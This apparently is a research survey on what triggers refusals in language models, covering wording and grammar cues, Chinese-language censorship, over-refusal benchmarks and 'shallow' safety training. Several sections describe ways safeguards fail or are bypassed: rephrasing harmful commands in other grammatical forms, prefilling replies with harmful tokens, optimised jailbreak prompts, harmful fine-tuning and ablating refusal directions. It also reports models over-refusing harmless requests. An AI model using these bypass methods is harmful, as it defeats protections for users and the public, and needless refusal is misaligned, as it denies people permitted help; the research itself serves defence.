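A model may refuse a request in one wording and answer it in another. According to the second explanation, models learn to refuse in response to cues that often accompany harmful requests in the training data, such as particular words, a hostile tone, the grammatical form of a sentence or its language. A model therefore refuses harmless requests that contain such a cue, and it may answer a harmful request that lacks one even though its hidden states encode the harm.

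This view is compatible with a learned refusal mechanism. For instance, the head that Frank proposed as a gate in Qwen3-8B attends to the sensitive word in a political question. The dispute is over what triggers the mechanism. If the trigger is harm or sensitivity that the model has recognised, refusals should track that recognition across different wordings, whereas if the trigger is the wording, refusals can change while the model's encoding of the request stays the same.

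### Withdrawing a claim and restoring it

Linguists distinguish the proposition a sentence expresses from the speaker's commitment to it. Saying "The moon landing was a hoax" commits the speaker to that claim. Turning the sentence into a question raises the claim without endorsing it, and answering "Yes" commits the speaker to it again. *Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) used this sequence to test whether refusal depends on the meaning of the whole message.

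The pattern was first seen in image generators, whose internal states outsiders cannot inspect, so the test was repeated in text on the open-weight model Qwen3.5-VL-27B. Each of 108 sets contained the same message as a direct statement, as a question, and as a question followed by an affirmation. The model refused 29.6% of the statements, 8.3% of the questions and 19.4% of the questions followed by an affirmation. If refusal depended only on the completed message, the model should have refused the statements and the affirmed questions at about the same rate.

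In 13 cases, the model refused the statement but did not refuse the plain question or the reaffirmed question. All 13 replies to the reaffirmed questions preserved the original claim and endorsed it, while none of the 12 valid replies to the plain questions did. The model evidently registered the affirmation, so a failure to understand it cannot explain why the model did not refuse the reaffirmed questions.

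To find an internal cause, Xu and colleagues took the hidden states at the last 21 tokens of each prompt, at one late layer. Let z(P) be those states for the statement, z(Q) for the question and z(QA) for the reaffirmed question. The difference that remains after the affirmation is

m = z(P) − z(QA)

When the researchers added m to the hidden states of the reaffirmed question without changing its text, the model refused in 12 of the 13 cases.

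This is less surprising than it sounds, because z(QA) + m equals z(P). Just before the model began its reply, the researchers had swapped in the hidden states of a prompt that it refused. The swap confirms that the relevant difference is present at that layer and those tokens, but doesn't show what the difference consists of.

Splitting m in two is more informative. If v is the direction from z(P) to z(Q), with length one, then

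m = (m·v)v + remainder

The part along v restored refusal in 11 of the 13 cases, while the remainder and random directions of matching size restored it in none. The model therefore failed to refuse mostly because some of the shift caused by the question remained. The effect of this remaining shift depends largely on its component along a separately estimated refusal direction. When the researchers removed that component, the part along v restored only one refusal. In 105 further samples, the affirmation reversed 63% of the drop that the question had caused along the refusal direction.

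Xu and colleagues selected the 13 cases by their outcome, so the 12 successes don't indicate how often affirmation fails to bring refusal back. The selection also leaves out the cases where affirmation did bring it back, so nobody can check whether m was smaller in those. When cases are selected on a single outcome, some of those outcomes may also have occurred by chance. In the image study, the researchers chose 300 prompts because the direct statement had failed to produce an image, but 49 of those statements produced one when resubmitted.

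The researchers partly addressed these worries with a test on new cases. They averaged m over the 13 cases and added the average to 15 other reaffirmed questions that the model had answered. This restored refusal in 11 of them, compared with at most two for random directions, and caused two new refusals among 26 harmless prompts. But the average of the part along v restored refusal in only two of the 15. The leftover effect of the question explains the original cases well, but the researchers have not shown that it takes the same form across messages.

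### Commands and other sentence forms

Grammar affects refusal in many models. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms and gave them to 16 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Every model complied more often with at least one of these forms than with the original commands, and each model's largest increase ranged from 15 to 71 percentage points across models.

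In these figures, a request counts as answered if the model complied at least once in ten attempts, which makes small weaknesses look larger. A model with a 7% chance of complying on each attempt would comply at least once in ten about half the time (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52).

The researchers also trained a probe on commands alone to separate harmful from harmless requests. When they tested it on all eight forms, its accuracy stayed around 70%. This doesn't fully support their conclusion that the models recognise harm equally well in every form, since 70% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy also depends only on which side of a threshold each request falls, so a rewording could weaken the harm signal considerably without changing accuracy much.

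An intervention on Gemma 2 2B gives better evidence. Klerings and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into many features that are easier to interpret, and found a feature that responds to commands. When they strengthened it, the model refused every harmful request it had previously answered that wasn't phrased as a command. Strengthening random features had this effect only 18% of the time. Strengthening the command feature also made the model refuse 49 to 66% of the harmless prompts it had answered, depending on their form. When they weakened the feature, the model still refused most of the harmful commands it had refused before. Refusal in this model thus seems to depend on both apparent harm and sentence form, though strong apparent harm often seems to be enough by itself.

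The imbalance probably comes from training data. In three open collections of post-training data, between 59 and 87% of the user prompts ended in a command, depending on the collection and the stage of training. Klerings and colleagues then trained two versions of a Llama 3.1 8B base model. The harmful requests in the first version's training data were all commands, while those in the second version's took varied forms. On the form where the first version complied most often, the varied examples cut compliance from 85% to 8%. But compliance with harmful commands rose from 0 to 23%, perhaps because the second version was trained on fewer of them. Since the two versions differed only in their safety examples, this is good evidence that the choice of examples can make refusal depend on grammar.

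### English and Chinese

Language is the cue in the case of GLM-Z1, which answered all 32 of Frank's English questions but refused some questions on the same subjects in Chinese. Frank reports these refusal rates:

| Model | Refusals in English (32 questions) | Refusals in Chinese (16 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1-9B | 0% | 18.8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 0% | 18.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | 0% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0% | 12.5% |
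| Qwen3-8B | 12.5% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 0% |

Half the English questions were milder than anything in the Chinese set, so the two columns are not directly comparable. Among the 16 harshest English questions, which are a fairer comparison, GLM-Z1 refused none. In Chinese it refused three of 16 by this table's count and four by another of Frank's counts. Even with four refusals, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if language made no difference.

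The pattern across models is more convincing, since the rate rose in five of the eight and fell in none. But it rose as much in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini as in GLM-Z1. Microsoft has no obvious reason to enforce Chinese censorship, so something else must contribute, such as the harsher question set or less safety training in Chinese.

Larger studies find no general tendency for models to refuse more in Chinese. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports 21,708 trials of nine models that process images as well as text. Several models refused more often in English, and the overall refusal rate was slightly lower in Chinese. However, Chinese prompts made all nine models, including those from outside China, more likely to adopt the Chinese state's framing, by 3 to 26 percentage points.

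*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports similar refusal rates for DeepSeek in English (2.5%) and Chinese (2.7%), but the subjects differed. English prompts about free speech and liberalism in China drew more refusals, while refusals in Chinese more often concerned the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule. An overall rate can hide such differences, so a test of language has to compare each question across languages.

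### Refusal by topic or by provocation

Frank distinguishes two patterns of refusal. A model with topic-set refusal declines anything about Tiananmen, including a plain question about what happened there. A model with provocation-graded refusal answers the plain question but declines a version that calls Xi Jinping a dictator. A simple equation makes the contrast precise:

log-odds of refusal = effect of the topic + b × harshness of the wording

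In topic-set refusal, the topic has a large effect and b is close to zero. In provocation-graded refusal, b is well above zero.

According to Frank, the Chinese models refuse based on topic, which suggests censorship, while Phi-4-mini refuses more often as questions become more provocative, which suggests ordinary safety training. The distinction is useful, but the reported counts don't establish it. Phi-4-mini refused none of the English questions, however harsh. The Chinese-language set has no milder questions to serve as a baseline, and the human reviewers found no refusals among Phi-4-mini's Chinese replies.

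Sanchez's experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base appears to show the effect of provocation more directly. The model preferred the true statement to all the false ones on 89% of neutral items and only 20% of provocative ones, but the full results are less orderly:

| Level | Items on which the true statement won | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 8 of 9 | +3.95 |
| Pointed | 2 of 9 | −4.42 |
| Accusatory | 3 of 8 | −2.30 |
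| Provocative | 1 of 5 | −6.18 |

The score drops sharply after the neutral level but does not decline steadily after that. Results for individual topics are even more erratic. On the origins of COVID, the true statement lost at the neutral and pointed levels but won at the accusatory level.

The levels also test different facts, so the drop need not come from framing. The neutral and provocative Tiananmen items have equally bland introductions ("Tiananmen Square events" and "Tiananmen Square legacy"), and the provocation is in the statements themselves. Longer statements are also at a disadvantage, because the margin sums log-probabilities over every token.

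Sanchez would have to state the same fact at all four levels of harshness to isolate the effect of framing. To isolate the effect of post-training, Sanchez would also have to compare the base model with its post-trained version.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) comes closer to isolating the topic. Each prompt has three versions, about China, another country and an unnamed place, which differ only in two city names and the word for the government. If a model refuses only the Chinese version, the sentence form cannot be the reason. The study also compared political and non-political requests of similar severity, and the difference in refusals between Chinese and American models was larger for the political ones. That comparison covers only four models from each country. Eight models can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so even the most extreme result would have a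 one in 70 chance of arising by luck.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

Research on over-refusal also supports this explanation, because it shows that a cue can trigger refusal even when the prompt is harmless. *XSTest* (2023), the first benchmark for this problem, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. When asked how to blow up a balloon, one version of Llama 2 replied that the question was meaningless and did not answer it. *XSTest* attributes such failures to "lexical overfitting", which means that models are too sensitive to certain words.

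OR-Bench (2024) expanded the approach to 80,000 prompts and found that, across 32 models, safer models also tended to refuse harmless requests more often. Safety training would produce this pattern if it simply made models more likely to refuse prompts containing risky words. But *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests in 21 open-weight models. Over-refusal on OR-Bench ranged from 0.26% to 40.7%, and the model with the highest rate still complied with 11.7% of harmful prompts, so a model can evidently refuse often without reliably recognising harm.

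Words for social groups can also trigger refusals. In an example quoted by Al Hasan and Biswas, a user wrote of being proud to be Jewish, and Llama 3 8B replied that it could not produce discriminatory content. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of the benign prompts that mentioned Jewish people, its highest rate for any group.

We can't tell from behaviour alone whether the model mistook these prompts for harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues found that the hidden states of some refused requests clustered with those of harmless requests, which suggests that the model sometimes refuses without making this mistake.

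### How training turns words into triggers

Examples in safety training usually pair a harmful request with a stock apology followed by a reason. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) separated the apology from the reason. They trained base models on 256 harmful requests and ordinary instructions, and varied only the replies to the harmful requests.

| Replies used to train Llama 3.1 8B | Safe XSTest prompts answered | Harmful requests answered, on two benchmarks |
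|---|---|---|
| Apology and reason | 39% | 2% and 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% and 6% |
| "Thank you for asking!" and reason | 44% | 2% and 4% |

Dropping the apology greatly reduced over-refusal but made the model slightly less safe. Surprisingly, a friendly opening caused nearly as much over-refusal as an apology (last row). Kim and Kim infer that any fixed opening makes a model more likely to link the reply to superficial features of the request. Varying the wording of the apology raised the share of safe prompts answered to 55%.

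They also tried to create triggers deliberately. For each of five words (drug, kill, money, steal and shoot), they trained a model on examples that included the apology only when the request contained that word. Each model then answered fewer harmless questions containing its trigger word than a model trained without apologies did, by 6 to 24 percentage points. The largest drop was for "money", but most of it also appeared in models trained on other words. Compliance on the "money" questions fell from 60% to 36% in the model trained on that word and to 42% in the other four. Only about six points of the drop are therefore specific to the trigger, which is three of the 50 test questions. The other words show somewhat larger specific effects.

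The harmless part of a harmful request can also trigger refusal. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) took harmful training requests and removed the harmful part. For example, a request about stealing documents from an office filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally. They then rewrote these harmless requests in three steps, each further from the original. Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of the harmless requests. Afterwards, it refused 71.4% of them and 45.4% of the most distant rewrites.

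The decline fits the idea that refusal spreads to requests resembling the training examples. But resemblance can't explain all the refusals. After safety training with general-purpose harmless examples, the same model also refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems, which have little in common with a request about burgling an office. When Xue and colleagues instead used 248 harmless examples built from the leftovers, refusals of the mathematics problems fell to 1%. The model may first have learned to refuse almost any request that didn't look like its harmless examples, which is a cruder rule than reacting to particular words.

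Even the first word of a question can come to trigger a refusal. *Safety Mirage* (2025) describes models for images and text that, after safety training, refused harmless questions beginning with "What".

### Masking the political intent

If refusal depends on the political subject, it should persist when the provocative request is removed. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, using seven models and 3,600 prompts derived from censored tweets and from questions that are sensitive in China. GPT-4o extracted each prompt's topics, and the researchers inserted them into a standard question asking whether the model could answer questions about those topics. They count any refusal of this masked version as censorship.

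Refusal rates fell in every model. GPT-4o's rate fell from 37.4% to 7.0%, Llama 3.3 70B's from 32.5% to 0.9%, and that of a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 from 25.8% to 11.8%. The topics alone therefore cannot explain most of the original refusals.

However, the masked prompt changes the request as well as the wording. The original might ask for a plan to undermine a government's diplomatic position, while the masked version only asks whether the model can discuss diplomacy. A model can say yes to that without revealing anything, so the drop doesn't show that it would supply the withheld information.

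The refusal rate for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 63.1% to 26.7%, but this drop needs careful interpretation because Yadav and colleagues excluded irrelevant and nonsensical replies, which made up 87% of the model's replies to the masked prompts. Only 3.5% of all its replies to those prompts were refusals.

In another experiment in the same study, the researchers kept the wording of the prompts but erased from the model's hidden states the information that distinguishes political prompts from other harmful ones. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 63.1% to 14.9%, which suggests that refusal depends on the model recognising a prompt as political and not only on surface wording. However, the erasure may have done wider damage, since it left Llama Guard 3, a moderation model, unable to function.

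### When a change of form changes the meaning

Defenders of current safety training can object that wording is often good evidence of intent. Someone who asks whether a slur is true may want to discuss it, while someone who asserts it probably doesn't. A question that calls a leader a dictator invites the model to agree. A model that responds differently when the wording changes may therefore be responding to meaning, not just to wording.

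Xu and colleagues accept part of this objection and say that treating a genuine question differently from an assertion is not in itself a failure. Their reaffirmed question, which includes an answer, is the best reply to the objection so far because it restores the speaker's commitment to the claim. But it can still read like the start of a discussion, and the model may have treated some of these questions that way. The objection has less force against needless refusals, because a request about a balloon, for example, is harmless in any grammatical form.

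Some apparent effects of wording may not come from the model. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models biological research tasks in matched sets of three that varied the riskiness of the target protein. Changing the general instructions that precede each request moved refusal rates by at most 7 percentage points in two Anthropic models, but by 27 to 87 points in three models from other companies. Nearly all refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign that the refusals arise somewhere in the company's service and not necessarily in the model. A refusal from a filter outside the model provides no information about the model's hidden states. The matched prompts also differ in more than the riskiness of the protein, since the sample set varies the software and the required binding strength.

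A clean paraphrase test would need people to check the rewordings before any model sees them. For each pair, they would judge whether both versions seek the same information, for the same apparent purpose and with the same commitment to any claim. Translations need the same check. Every form would have to appear with both harmful and harmless requests, so that researchers could separate the terms in

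refusal rate = baseline + effect of meaning + effect of form + effect of the combination

The researchers would run the model directly, with fixed instructions and no outside filter, and sample many replies to each version. They would report results for every request, including those where rewording changed nothing.

Researchers would also measure how strongly the hidden states encode harm or sensitivity for each version of the request, since a probe's accuracy can stay constant while the signal weakens. If refusals fall but the signal does not, the wording affects refusal independently of that signal. If both fall, the model may encode the reworded request as less harmful.

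## Third explanation: safety training changed only a thin layer of behaviour

According to the third explanation, a model gets its facts and most of its abilities from the first stage of training, and safety training only adds a thin layer that makes it refuse. The facts stay where they were, so researchers can still find them. Researchers call this kind of training "shallow", but they use the word for several different claims:

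- **Shallow in the reply:** safety training mainly changed the probabilities of the first few output tokens.
- **Shallow in the network:** refusal depends on a small number of directions, neurons or weights.
- **Shallow in content:** post-training taught the model a style and left its knowledge alone.

None of these implies the others. Changing a few weights can alter every token of a reply, while training that changes only the opening phrase can make tiny adjustments to billions of weights. A model could also keep all its knowledge after training that changed every token of its replies.

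### Knowledge first, style later

The claim about content is the oldest of the three. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) called it the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in the first stage of training, and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a few examples should be enough for the later training. They trained a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and replies. Human judges rated its replies equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons.

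Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples showed a full or partial refusal. The trained model still replied safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, though to only six of the ten with malicious intent. Thirteen examples can hardly teach a model what is dangerous, so it must have relied on what it had learned before this training. But the 24 safe replies weren't all refusals, because some sensitive prompts have safe answers that any helpful model might give.

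"Knowledge" and "format" are vague terms, and critics have pointed out that performance on many tasks keeps improving with more post-training. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the vague terms with a quantity. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ,

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

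The program may contain training examples, extra weights or a prompt. If C is small, the model needs little added information to do the task. Nobody can compute C exactly, but the size of any program that works is an upper bound on it. The tasks covered mathematics, translation and following instructions, and programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong results on some of them.

The results also partly support the critics. Base models could reach strong scores, but their best scores sometimes required programs of several gigabytes. Post-training shortened the programs needed for the same scores by several orders of magnitude. So on these tasks, post-training did more than change style; it made existing abilities much easier to access. The experiments did not cover refusal. A short program can also change a model thoroughly, since a program that trains the model on a few examples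 may change every weight.

Shrivastava and Holtzman found that probes from base models often work on post-trained models, which is more direct evidence that refused knowledge survives post-training. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites a related result, in which post-training changed the refusal direction but preserved the model's representations of knowledge.

### Comparing two models token by token

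The claim about the reply comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They found that on a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, the post-trained Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its replies with one of two stock refusal phrases.

They then started the base model's replies with a stock refusal phrase and let it continue. The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had already learned from ordinary writing that text beginning with a refusal rarely goes on to give instructions. Post-training could therefore make a model look safe just by changing how its replies begin.

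To find out whether post-training does this, Qi and colleagues paired each instruction x with a harmful answer y. At each position k, they gave both models the instruction and the answer so far, and compared their predictions for the next token:

D(k) = Σ P_post(v | x, y<k) · log [P_post(v | x, y<k) ÷ P_base(v | x, y<k)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and y<k is the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models' predictions are identical and grows as they diverge.

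In an invented example, a harmful answer has three tokens, and at each position a model either continues the answer or switches to a refusal.

| Position | Base model continues the answer | Post-trained model continues the answer | D(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.99 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.002 |

At position 1, the divergence is 0.95 × log(0.95 ÷ 0.10) + 0.05 × log(0.05 ÷ 0.90) = 1.99, using natural logarithms. The post-trained model looks much safer because it writes the full answer with probability 0.05 × 0.70 × 0.97, or about 3%, compared with 84% for the base model. But if the first two tokens are already in place, it finishes the answer 97% of the time, almost as often as the base model.

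In Llama 2 and Gemma models, D(k) was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar curve for Llama 3 models, falling from about 1.8 to 0.5. Consistent with this, Llama 2 almost never complied with the harmful instructions under normal conditions, but it gave a harmful reply 42.1% of the time when its response was started with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time with the first 40.

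The real layer is thicker than the one in the invented example, since 43% of replies did not get the judge's worst rating even after 40 harmful tokens. A falling curve is also weak evidence about refusal in particular, because it reflects everything that post-training changes, not just safety. Bach and colleagues found that the tokens the base model favoured more than the post-trained model did were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work in which base and post-trained models also converged over the course of replies unrelated to safety.

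Qi and colleagues' experiment with further training is better evidence. Training Llama 2 on harmful examples raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 88.9%. When they repeated the training with a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens of a reply and a weak one on later changes, the rate reached only 4.6%.

Training with no harmful purpose can also change how a model begins its replies. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes how models trained to carry out tasks such as navigating websites began their replies to harmful requests by starting to do what was asked. Adding the first words of a refusal to the start of the replies restored many of the refusals.

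### Why training stops near the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute this thin layer to the training data. People who write example replies have no reason to start a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it, so the data contains few such replies. Training by reward has the same gap, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening that could be penalised.

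Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. When a model trains on an example refusal, the loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The training signal that raises the token's score has strength

1 − p

If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, the training signal for that word is 0.98, close to its maximum. Once the refusal has started, the base model can already continue it. If it gives a later word a probability of 0.95, the signal for that word is only 0.05. Training therefore acts mostly on the words that start the refusal.

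Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for the case where p approaches 1. When they measured p in two Llama base models, it rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5. That would only halve the signal, so the mechanism probably explains just part of the concentration. Bach and colleagues propose instead that later tokens receive weaker training signals because they depend on longer chains of computation.

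Because models tend to continue the text already written, a reply can turn harmful after its opening too. Lyu and colleagues found that a short stretch of harmful text can do this even after a long refusal. If so, longer refusals aren't enough, and the model must also learn to recover once harmful text has appeared.

### Training refusals further into the reply

Qi and colleagues tried to train Llama 2 to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. They built 256 examples, each consisting of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model trained on the refusal alone. Otherwise, the training response began with 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and then switched to the refusal. They also mixed in ordinary instructions, paired with the model's own earlier replies, to preserve its other behaviour.

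| Test of Llama 2 7B | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer in place | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens in place | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Prompts optimised to defeat refusal (two benchmarks) | 36.5% and 65.6% | 18.4% and 19.0% |
| Varied sampling of replies (two benchmarks) | 54.9% and 84.3% | 11.3% and 1.0% |

The training also raised D(k) at later positions, and the model's score on a general test of helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The improvement on the last two tests is more impressive because the training examples did not resemble those attacks, whereas the first two tests used harmful openings of a length the model had seen in training.

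The protection weakens as the opening gets longer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Gemma 2 9B that had received this kind of training. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, it refused in 47 to 61% of cases, depending on the benchmark, compared with at most 1.3% for the ordinary post-trained version. Zhang and colleagues conclude that deeper training only moves the point of failure to later in the answer. This understates the benefit, since the model still refused about half the time after an opening more than ten times as long as any in Qi and colleagues' tests.

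Their own remedy needs no training. They inserted the chat template's marker for the start of the model's turn again partway through the harmful answer, and most well-aligned models then refused. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, had refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens. With the marker reinserted, it refused more than 95% of the time even after 500. The model could evidently still refuse deep into the reply, but it had learned to do so where a turn begins. The marker may also have triggered refusal more easily than it would at the start, because the model could by then see the harmful answer as well as the request.

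How deep safety training reaches also depends on how developers organise it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training schedule with a standard method and measures how strongly each suppresses the tokens of unsafe replies. Between token positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged one. The standard method still had some effect that far into the reply, so "only a few tokens deep" is too strong a description of these models.

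### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models can generate hundreds of tokens before they reply. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested whether this reasoning affects refusal. They gave four models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, generated five chains of reasoning for each prompt, and sampled five replies from each chain. Replies that shared a chain agreed with each other much more than replies that shared only a prompt, so the reasoning influences whether the model refuses.

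They then took 32 prompts for which compliance depended heavily on the reasoning, and looked for where in the reasoning the outcome was settled. In a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often settled it. For one prompt, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00, on a scale from 0 to 1. The deciding point had moved from the start of the reply to the start of the reasoning, but the outcome was just as sensitive to a few words. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety rules, the outcome was settled more gradually.

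*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports, more pessimistically, that the hidden state at the first reasoning token already predicts whether the model will refuse, and that later deliberation has little influence. The two results can be reconciled. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose their 32 prompts because the outcome varied. On clearly harmful or clearly harmless prompts, a model usually gives the same verdict whatever reasoning it writes first, so an early prediction can be accurate without showing that reasoning never matters.

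Developers can also choose where in its output a model decides how to respond. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model writes an assessment of the request, commits to a decision and then replies. It diverges from its counterpart without safety training throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision and less afterwards. When the decision was overwritten, replies became safer or less safe depending on the new decision. The safety training therefore still acts mainly on one stretch of text, but that stretch now includes a judgement of the request.

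Diffusion language models start with a blank reply and fill in its positions over many steps, not necessarily from left to right, so the first token in the reply may not be the first one written. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) found that refusal words appeared among such a model's leading candidates even when it ended up writing an unsafe answer, but they didn't stay there long enough to be chosen. For these models, how long a refusal lasts during writing matters more than its position in the reply.

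### How few components refusal needs

The second claim is that the thin layer lies inside the network. The best-known evidence is the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues removed with little loss of ability. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) studied neurons, the individual units of the small networks in each layer. Copying the activity of about 20,000 neurons from a model with more safety training into one with less recovered over 90% of the safer model's performance. These neurons made up 2.9 to 5.7% of the total, depending on the model, and copying random sets of the same size did not have this effect.

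These components depend on one another, so they can't be moved freely as a separate module. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplanted weights from safety-trained models into versions without that training. One block, layers 8 to 11, had the strongest effect in all six searches, but transplanting additional blocks sometimes reduced refusals of malicious prompts.

Refusal is harder to isolate in reasoning models. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed a refusal direction from their four models, compliance with harmful requests rose less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5 to 30% of their original value. A single direction may therefore describe refusal better in older chat models than in newer models.

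### Changes below the surface

If safety training affected only refusals, the parts of the model that write harmful answers should look the same before and after it. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found that they do not. They took harmful replies from versions of each model whose refusals had been disabled, and scored every weight W by

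I(W) = W · ∂L/∂W, where L = −log P(harmful reply | request)

Setting W to zero changes the loss L by roughly −I(W), so a strongly negative score means the weight helps the model write the harmful reply. The researchers excluded weights that also mattered for ordinary tasks, then pruned the highest-ranked of the rest by setting them to zero.

Pruning 0.0005 to 0.001% of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion parameters) sharply reduced harmful output. Pruning weights chosen using only requests for malicious software also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. Models that could no longer refuse often produced incoherent text instead of a harmful answer, so extra refusals don't fully explain the reduction. Pruning random weights of similar size did not have the same effect, and the method could not remove factual knowledge as cleanly. Side effects included worse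 instruction-following and more refusals of harmless questions about finance.

The comparison with base models is the most direct evidence on whether safety training made only shallow changes. Pruning could reduce harmful output in post-trained models with little loss on a trivia test, but the same reduction in base models lowered trivia scores more. An earlier version of the study, presented at an ICML 2026 workshop as *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, describes this as greater "compression" of the weights behind harmful output. Safety training had apparently reorganised those weights rather than only keeping them from being used.

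Post-trained models have also had more training of every kind, and Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that its effect is hard to distinguish from that of safety training. Mistral 7B Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, showed no such separation once its refusals were disabled. In saved versions of OLMo 3 7B, the separation went beyond refusal only after the stage that trained the model to favour good replies over bad ones. These comparisons make safety training the most likely cause, though only a controlled experiment could confirm it.

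The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. A little training on harmful examples restored most of their ability to write harmful answers, although some restored answers had the right structure but lacked usable content. Much of the knowledge had therefore survived the pruning. Orgad and colleagues claim that the pruned weights are necessary for harmful output, not that they are the whole mechanism.

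### Harmfulness across the training of OLMo

In *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, Maruyama and Pace computed harmfulness directions for 39 saved versions of the same model, starting with the untrained one. They covered seven categories of harm, such as violence and financial crime.

Their first result was that the directions separated harmful from harmless prompts very well even in the untrained version, which cannot have had any concept of harm. The directions could do this because the prompts differed in vocabulary and structure, so good separation alone does not show that a model represents harm. With carefully matched prompts, the untrained version scored near chance, and the scores generally rose during training.

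Maruyama and Pace also compared the directions themselves and found that the largest single change came between the base model and the first stage of post-training. Later stages mostly preserved that change. This counts against the idea that post-training leaves the model's internal representations unchanged. But the directions for all seven categories changed together, so training may have rotated the whole coordinate system without teaching the model anything new about harm. Maruyama and Pace do not settle this question, and they do not know how many training steps separate the base model from the first post-trained version.

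OLMo's harmfulness directions had already shifted by the end of the first post-training stage, before the change that Orgad and colleagues found by pruning. At that point, the separation of harmful output still depended on refusal. Post-training therefore seems to have changed the model's internals in at least two ways, at different times.

None of this contradicts the token-by-token comparison, because two networks with different weights can produce nearly the same text. So safety training can change only a small part of the reply while still changing the network's deeper layers.

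### What shallowness explains

Shallow safety training is a good explanation for why refused answers stay in the model, because training that mostly rewards a new opening does little to change the facts the model encodes. Deeper training might also leave those facts intact, since a model can learn to stop halfway through an answer without forgetting it. Unlearning, which does target the facts, brought recognition of the right answers close to the baseline in most of Dingeto's tests. The facts may therefore survive because refusal training doesn't target them, however deep it goes. Probing a model for refused answers before and after recovery training would help settle this.

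The thin-layer explanation does much less to explain which requests a model refuses. A high D(1) on harmful instructions means that training changed how replies to them begin, but the model still has to tell these instructions from the ones it answers. It must do this either by recognising harm, as in the first explanation, or by responding to particular words and sentence forms, as in the second. GLM-Z1 refuses some questions in Chinese and none in English, which is equally compatible with a thin layer and a thick one.

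A change to the first few tokens also explains refusals better than it explains other ways of withholding an answer. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, answered most of Frank's sensitive questions in Chinese with propaganda, not refusals. A refusal can be a one-sentence apology, while a slanted history of Tiananmen has to stay slanted throughout the reply. Either the opening commits the model to the official account, which it then continues from its training text, or post-training changed much more than the opening. The token-by-token studies tested harmful instructions, not political questions, so their results don't show which explanation is correct.

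## The reverse case: models that recognise a problem and answer anyway

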